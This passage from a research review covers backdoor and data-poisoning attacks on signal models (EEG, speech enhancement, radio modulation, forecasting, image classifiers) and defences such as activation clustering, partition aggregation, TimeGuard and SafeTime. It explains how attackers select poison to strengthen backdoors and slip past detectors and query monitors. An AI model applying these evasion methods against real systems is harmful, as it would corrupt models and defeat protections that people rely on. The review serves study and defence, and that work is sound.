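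The attacker measures the distance between the target pattern p and the true values y that followed each window:

distance = ‖y − p‖

The attacker poisons the windows with the smallest and largest distances. The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for a model that forecasts data from an electricity transformer. The error is the average gap between the model's forecast and the one the attacker wants, so lower is better for the attacker. A model without a backdoor had an error of 0.781.

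| Windows poisoned | Error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.408 | 0.008 |
| All similar to the pattern | 0.372 | 0.007 |
| All dissimilar | 0.333 | 0.030 |
| A quarter similar | 0.307 | 0.027 |
| Half similar | 0.300 | 0.018 |
| Three-quarters similar | 0.317 | 0.019 |

An even mix clearly beat random windows and similar ones. Its lead over dissimilar windows is about as large as the variation between runs, so that advantage is less certain. Xiang and colleagues argue that if all the poisoned windows are of one kind, the model links the pattern to the features they share instead of to the trigger. This doesn't explain why random windows, which are also varied, did worst.

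The choice of variables for the trigger mattered more than the choice of windows. Placing the trigger in randomly chosen variables raised the error from 0.312 in the standard attack to 0.589, and placing it at random times raised it to 0.435. The attacker also runs the training and changes the loss function to give the poisoned windows more weight. *TimeGuard* (2026) calls this attack less practical than BackTime, an earlier forecasting attack that alters only the dataset.

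*Ouroboros* (Zhou, Huang and Yan, 2026) attacks speech enhancement models, which remove background noise. Such a model learns from pairs of noisy and clean recordings of the same speech. The attacker replaces some of these pairs with ones whose input is a clean recording and whose desired output is silence. The trained model then removes noise as usual but outputs silence when someone speaks in a quiet room, so the attacker never has to add a trigger.

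The attacker ranks the pairs by the signal-to-noise ratio of the noisy recording x compared with the clean one y:

ratio = 10 · log₁₀(‖y‖² / ‖x − y‖²)

With 10% of the pairs poisoned, one model output silence for 76.3% of clean recordings when the attacker replaced random pairs, 99.4% when the attacker replaced the least noisy pairs, and 91.9% with the noisiest. For a second model, the figures were 94.7%, 99.3% and 98.8%. Replacing the least noisy pairs may have worked best because it also removes the examples that would teach the model to leave nearly clean speech unchanged. That does not explain why replacing the noisiest pairs also worked better than replacing random ones.

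In both studies, poisoning examples from either end of the ranking worked better than poisoning examples chosen at random. Poisoning one end of a ranking removes a whole group of similar examples from the clean data, while poisoning at random leaves clean examples that resemble each poisoned one. Those clean examples may weaken the backdoor, but neither study tested this.

### Radio signals

In two studies, Salmi and Bogucka planted backdoors in classifiers that identify a radio signal's modulation. Both studies used simulated signals made up of symbols, short blocks of measurements that carry data on many frequencies at once. The attacker alters some symbols before transmission and changes their labels to one target modulation.

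In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification*, the trigger is distortion from the transmitter's amplifier, which cuts off any measurement whose amplitude exceeds a threshold A. The attacker raises measurements within 10% of the threshold to just above it. If A is 1, a measurement of 0.93 becomes slightly more than 1, while one of 0.85 stays the same. The altered measurements therefore depend on each symbol's peaks. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker transmits an estimate of this distortion at the same time as the legitimate signal.

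With 5% of the symbols poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB, where the signal is about six times as powerful as the noise. Two earlier attacks needed to poison 12% and 15% of the symbols to reach the same success rate. With 5% poisoned, the new attack's success rate stayed above 92% from −8 dB to 10 dB.

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, instead put the trigger in the part of the symbol that the classifier is most sensitive to. They divided each symbol of 640 measurements into 10 or 20 windows and used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. SHAP repeatedly swaps random sets of windows for windows from other signals and records how the probability of the target modulation changes. The attacker picks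 the window with the highest average contribution. These calculations need a model's outputs, so an attacker with only the training data would have to use a surrogate model.

The trigger mixes the median of the target modulation's signals in that window with the direction in which those signals vary most. The table compares its success rate against one type of network with those of two earlier attacks.

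| Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise at random positions | Same trigger for every input | SHAP-guided window |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

The SHAP-guided attack outperforms the other two by a wide margin in heavy noise, but barely outperforms the second attack when the signal is clear. The three attacks also use different triggers, so the lead cannot be attributed to position alone. Testing the same trigger in a random window would show whether position explains the lead.

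The poisoning rate is unclear too. Salmi and Bogucka set it to about 4% for all three attacks, but they calculate this figure by dividing 20 measurements by 512, which gives the share of each signal that the attacker alters. They don't give the share of symbols poisoned. Neither study explains how the attacker picked the symbols to poison or compares ways of picking them, so both provide evidence only about where to put a trigger within a signal.

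### Choosing the class

An attacker can also choose which class to poison. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, attacked a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen truck recordings as cars. The trained classifier labelled 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

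Dahme argues that a rare class makes the attack hard to notice, because even if the classifier gets every truck wrong, overall accuracy can fall by no more than the trucks' share of the data. This limit follows from arithmetic and would apply to any sensor. The experiment does not show that the choice of class matters, since it tested only trucks relabelled as cars.

The unchanged accuracy is also puzzling, because mislabelling 95.7% of trucks should have lowered it by about 2.6 percentage points if the clean model had labelled them correctly. The clean model may therefore have already mislabelled most trucks, perhaps as other vehicles. The 48 poisoned recordings are only 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the trucks in the training data. Adding a visible patch to the poisoned spectrograms didn't create a working backdoor, since the classifier mislabelled trucks equally often with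 and without the patch.

Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, swapped labels in radar recordings of hand gestures, either between gestures that follow similar paths, such as push and pull, or between gestures that follow different paths. They found that the paths had a large effect on the attack's performance. People also find it harder to spot swapped push and pull labels on radar heatmaps than swapped cat and dog labels on photographs.

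### Comparing the selection rules

The table lists the four studies that compared selecting which recordings to poison with choosing them at random. The figures are success rates, except in the last row, which gives an error rate where lower is better for the attacker.

| Signal | Best choice tested | Share poisoned | Random choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, EEGNet | Least model change and isolated | 5% of all recordings | 82.8% | 92.7% |
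| Spoken commands | Hardest for a surrogate | 5% of one class | 21.0% | 79.5% |
| Speech enhancement, first model | Least noisy | 10% of all pairs | 76.3% | 99.4% |
| Electricity forecasts | Half similar, half dissimilar | 10% of all windows | 0.408 | 0.300 |

The EEG attack changes labels and favours recordings that are easy for the model to classify, while the spoken-command attack keeps labels and favours hard ones. Image attacks show the same difference. The forecasting results partly fit, since that attack also replaces the correct values, and it worked better on windows unlike the target pattern than on similar ones.

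The sizes of the gains are not comparable because the studies share no dataset, trigger or model, and they differ in how they calculate the poisoning rate and how often they repeat each test. The EEG figures average five repetitions for each person and the forecasting figures average three runs, while the spoken-command comparison relies on single runs of an attack that is unstable at low poisoning rates.

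The gain also depends on how well random choice already works. On one hand-movement dataset, poisoning randomly chosen recordings succeeded 96.6% of the time with EEGNet, so no selection rule could add more than 3.4 points. On the other, it succeeded only 33.1% of the time with ShallowCNN, and choosing the recordings nearest the cluster centres raised this to 91.9%. Both results come from the same study and use the same type of trigger, so a larger gain in speech than in EEG is weak evidence that speech is more vulnerable to selection.

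## Defending against an attacker who chooses

A selection rule that makes a backdoor more effective may also change how easily a defender can find the poisoned examples. Most detectors look for training examples that are unusual for their label, so detection depends largely on how unusual the attacker's chosen examples are.

### Searching the training data for poison

*Activation clustering* is one of the best-known detectors. According to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. A clean airplane image has the features of an airplane, while a poisoned one might have the features of a ship and a trigger. This difference should show up in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The method works as follows:

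1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record their activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Compress each list of activations into a few numbers, because clustering is unreliable in many dimensions.
4. Use k-means to divide the examples into two groups.
5. Decide whether one of the groups is poisoned, then repeat for the other labels.

The last step is difficult because k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. One rule is to discard any group that holds less than a set share of its class. The same survey notes that the activations of clean and poisoned examples don't separate well if the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

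Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, tested activation clustering on radio signals. The method reliably detected the poisoned dataset when the trigger covered more than about 25 of the 128 measurements, and the attack needed a trigger that large to work well. However, 40% of the signals in the target class were poisoned, whereas an attacker who relabels 100 CIFAR-10 images poisons only about 2% of the target class.

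### Poison near the decision boundary

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) found that randomly chosen poison is easier to defend against than poison chosen near the decision boundary. Most randomly chosen images lie close to the centre of their own class in the network's internal representation. The closer an image is to that centre, the farther its poisoned version tends to be from the target class, so random poison often forms a separate group.

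Their attacker uses a surrogate trained on clean data and picks images for which:

|p(true label) − p(target label)| ≤ 0.2

For example, the rule selects a cat image that the surrogate rates 50% "cat" and 40% "airplane", but not one rated 95% and 1%. It selected about 100 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, so lower is better for the defender.

| Trigger | Defence | Random choice | FUS | Near the boundary |
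|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| BadNets | Activation clustering | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.5% |
| BadNets | Spectral signatures | 0.5% | 4.7% | 20.2% |
| BadNets | Anti-backdoor learning | 16.8% | 17.3% | 31.3% |
| Blended | None | 89.7% | 93.1% | 86.5% |
| Blended | Activation clustering | 77.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% |
| Blended | Spectral signatures | 43.7% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
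| Blended | Anti-backdoor learning | 57.2% | 55.1% | 65.7% |

Spectral signatures removes the examples that stand out most along the main direction in which a class varies. Anti-backdoor learning isolates the examples with the lowest training loss, then trains the model to unlearn them. These examples are often poisoned because models learn triggers quickly.

With BadNets, choosing images near the boundary raised the attack's success rate under activation clustering from 0.6% to 20.5%, though the defence still stopped most of the attack. With Blended, activation clustering did little against any of the three selection methods, so the choice of images hardly mattered. The results measure how much of the attack survived, not how many poisoned images each detector found.

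Choosing images for concealment lowers the attack's success rate when there is no defence. In experiments by He and colleagues, mixing 70% boundary images with 30% random ones reduced this loss. With BadNets, the mixture succeeded 98.5% of the time without a defence and 17.5% against spectral signatures. Images that the surrogate classified with high confidence did worse than random ones against the defences. LPS favours such images, so its poison may be easier to detect, although He and colleagues did not test LPS.

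The method also helped an attacker who could reach only 1% of the training set and poisoned a tenth of that, or 50 images. Against the spectral signatures defense, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with boundary images and 0.6% with random ones. A defender who knows about the method could inspect images near a trusted model's decision boundary, but many of those will be clean, and discarding them all would remove useful training data.

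### Uneven success across classes

Selection can also leave a backdoor that works well on some classes and poorly on others. Wei, He and colleagues (2025) found this with a faint trigger in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, where FUS picked very different numbers of images from different classes. With 1% of ImageNet-10 poisoned and a blended trigger at 5% strength, the FUS attack had a success rate of 49.5% overall but no more than 30% in several classes.

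A defender might be able to use this unevenness in two ways, though Wei and colleagues studied it only to improve the attack. Testing a suspected trigger on each class separately could reveal a backdoor that looks weak on average. If a detector flags a group of samples labeled "airplane", the defender can also check whether most of them look like members of one or two other classes. But a backdoor that works on only one class can be harder to detect than one that works on every class, according to research described in the 2021 survey.

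An attacker can remove both clues by poisoning equal numbers from each class. Wei and colleagues do this with a gradient-based influence method, searching only the images nearest each class's centre. This raised the overall success rate in the example above to 57.5%, with more than 50% in every class. The attacker therefore has a reason to spread the poison evenly even if no defender is looking for imbalance.

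### Detectors that watch a series of inputs

A service can look for evasion attacks by comparing each new query with earlier ones. It stores a compact description of every query, measures the distance from a new query to its nearest stored neighbours, and raises an alarm if the average distance is too small:

alarm if (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m < threshold

Here d₁ to dₘ are the distances to the m nearest stored queries. An optimisation attack such as AutoZOOM stands out because it sends thousands of slightly different versions of one image. A transfer attack sends one altered version of each image, and these may differ from each other as much as ordinary queries do.

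Selection therefore helps the attacker avoid the pattern of similar queries that the detector flags. In Suya's hybrid attack on CIFAR-10, the first ten successes took about two queries each, and every query was for a different image. The next ten needed an optimisation attack and took about 125 queries each, many of them close to each other. A monitor is more likely to catch this second stage, unless the attacker spreads the queries across many accounts.

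Comparing queries is harder with sensor data. Overlapping windows share most of their measurements, and someone who sits still for an hour produces many similar recordings. A threshold strict enough to catch an attacker may also flag ordinary users.

Other monitors check each input separately and count the suspicious ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If an attacker alters all 10,000 inputs in a stream, the detector raises about 9,000 alarms. If the attacker alters only ten, it raises about nine correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are correct. A defender who looks for a rise in total alarms could easily miss the extra nine.

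A defender can also make selection harder by withholding information, for example by returning labels without probabilities or, in a radio receiver, by hiding which measurements the subsampler keeps.

### Guarantees that hold for any choice of examples

Some defences limit the damage without trying to find the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes one that trains many models on separate parts of the dataset and lets them vote:

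1. Use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's contents into a number, to assign each example to one part of the data.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all the models, and output the label with the most votes.

Because the assignment depends only on an example's own contents, adding or removing one example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. That vote might move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer cannot change as long as:

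number of examples added or removed < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

Suppose 1,000 models vote 701 to 299. Even if an attacker adds or removes 200 examples and each change switches one vote, the result is still 501 to 499. With 201 changes, the attacker could force a tie. The calculation already assumes that every change switches a vote in the attacker's favor, so no selection rule can do better.

Altering an example counts as removing the original and adding a new version. The hash function may put the new version in a different part, so one altered example can change two votes. A vote of 701 to 299 is therefore safe against 100 altered examples, not 200. This matters when comparing attacks, because some add poisoned copies and others replace the originals.

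*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. Suppose an input with a trigger receives 701 votes for "airplane" and 299 for "ship". If the attacker added no more than 200 examples, the models would also have voted "airplane" without them, so the poisoning did not cause that result. The vote has to be this decisive on the triggered input itself, because a large majority on the clean version guarantees nothing about the triggered one.

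The main drawback is lower accuracy. Dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 1,000 models leaves each with 50, or about five per class. Models trained on so little data make more mistakes and disagree more often, which also narrows the margin of the vote. Using fewer parts makes each model more accurate but gives the attacker fewer votes to overcome.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples in one set of experiments, but against only 20 in another. Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, so the limit of 20 covers ten altered examples. Many of the selective attacks on image classifiers use between 20 and several hundred poisoned examples, which can exceed that limit. A few fall within it, such as the Narcissus attack that used two poisoned images. However, these studies used different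 datasets and models.

In the second set of experiments, a version of the method designed for changed labels certified half of the test images against 176 label changes. This result does not apply to a backdoor attacker who also adds a trigger to the images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by letting models share data. The method divides the dataset into smaller parts and uses each part to train several models. With nine parts, each part might go to three of nine models, so each model sees about a third of the data. Poisoning one part can affect three votes out of nine, the same share as one vote out of three. But some of those three models may already vote for the attacker's label, so the attacker gains nothing by changing them. By accounting for these models, the defender can often guarantee the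 answer against more poison.

These guarantees hold only if the training algorithm always produces the same model from the same data. They do not cover an attacker who controls the order in which the algorithm uses the data. They also offer little protection against an attacker who can discard most of a dataset, since every discarded example counts towards the limit.

### Defences for time-series forecasts

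Two defences published in 2026 protect models that forecast several related quantities, or channels, such as traffic at different points on a road network. *TimeGuard*, published in May, adapted 13 existing defences to this task and found that most did poorly. The attacks altered only 30% of the channels, so methods that judged a whole window of data missed the changes among the unaltered channels. Methods that looked for unusual training losses also failed, because poisoned and clean windows soon had similar losses.

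TimeGuard judges each channel separately and trains the forecaster on a pool of windows that it considers reliable:

1. Train a second model to reconstruct the past from the future, and favour windows that it reconstructs well. The attack teaches the model to predict a pattern from a trigger, but not the reverse.
2. Compare each window with its nearest neighbours, and favour those that differ most. Poisoned windows tend to resemble each other.
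3. Begin training on the windows that pass both tests.
4. Gradually admit more windows that have low losses and are unlike their neighbours.

On traffic data poisoned by BackTime, TimeGuard raised the average gap between the forecast and the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3. The best earlier defence reached 22.4 and needed trusted clean data. TimeGuard's error on clean traffic data rose by 2.5%. On data from an electricity transformer, it rose by 8% under one attack and 14% under another.

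*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) introduced SafeTime, which looks for the values that the attacker wants the model to predict rather than for the trigger. The attacker can vary the trigger, but must repeatedly follow it with values that teach the model the wrong forecast. SafeTime searches for unusual patterns that recur within or across channels, and compares them with data from the same times on other days so that it does not flag an ordinary rush hour. It then replaces all the training targets in a suspicious channel with estimates based on the other channels.

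The table gives average results across five datasets and six forecasting models. An attack succeeds if the forecast is closer to the attacker's pattern than to the true values, which sometimes happens by chance. The TDBA attack varies the delay between the trigger and the pattern.

| Defence | BackTime success | Change in clean error | TDBA success | Change in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – | 54.0% | – |
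| None, trigger absent | 15.1% | – | 35.5% | – |
| TimeGuard | 31.1% | +3.9% | 55.1% | +6.2% |
| SafeTime | 13.8% | −8.0% | 32.0% | −3.9% |

SafeTime lowered the error on clean data because the poisoning had already made the forecasts worse. Obioma and colleagues ran TimeGuard with its published settings, but they developed the competing method.

They also tested two attacks that choose which channels and time segments to poison. One chooses based on how well a neural network can reconstruct the data, and the other based on the data's frequencies. On the attacks' default forecasting model, the trigger raised the success rate by 58 to 100 percentage points before SafeTime and by at most 5 points afterwards. Across all six models, the largest increase after SafeTime was 12 points. Choosing where to put the poison did not help much because the attacker still had to teach the model the false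 forecast.

Replacing the targets can increase the error on clean data when there are few channels. On a weather dataset with 21 channels, SafeTime wrongly flagged nine during one attack, and the error tripled from 10.1 to 30.3.

An attacker who knows how SafeTime works can use it to choose what to poison. In one test, the attacker ran the defence on the poisoned data, changed the patterns in the flagged channels and tried again. SafeTime still found 351 of the 352 poisoned channels. The attacker then restored the flagged channels and kept the one SafeTime had missed, which was in the electricity dataset. The trigger raised the success rate on that channel by 54 to 57 points without the defence and by 50 to 56 points with it. The attacker had to give up the other 95 poisoned channels in that dataset, but that may not matter to someone who needs only one false forecast.

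Neither defence works on a classifier without changes. SafeTime replaces a false forecast with an estimate from other channels, while an activity recogniser gives a single label to all its channels together. TimeGuard also requires a separate forecast for each channel to select which parts of a window to use for training.

### Testing defences against selected poison

Testing a defence only against randomly chosen poisoned images can make it look much stronger than it is. In He and colleagues' experiments with BadNets, activation clustering stopped the attack almost completely when the images were random, but one attack in five still succeeded when they were near the boundary. Researchers should also report the success rate without the defence, because selecting images lowered it in these experiments, and the success rate with the defence doesn't show that drop.

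Evaluations should test defences against several selection rules, including ones designed for concealment and ones designed for effectiveness, and against an attacker who can run the defence and choose again, as in the SafeTime experiments. SafeTime detected 351 out of 352 channels, which is a good average, but the one it missed was enough for a working backdoor.

Researchers should report the worst poisoned set they found as well as the average, since an attack's success rate can vary from 3% to 80% with the choice of examples alone. The worst result also depends on how many sets they tried. If one set in 100 defeats a defence, a test of five random sets has a 95% chance of missing all such sets, and a test needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. An attacker who searches systematically may need far fewer. Researchers should therefore also report how many sets they tried and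 how they chose them.

For backdoors, reporting results for each class would show whether a few classes are vulnerable despite a low average success rate. Subtracting the success rate without the trigger would show how much the backdoor contributes. TDBA, for example, has a success rate of 32% after SafeTime, but the trigger accounts for only 3 percentage points of that.
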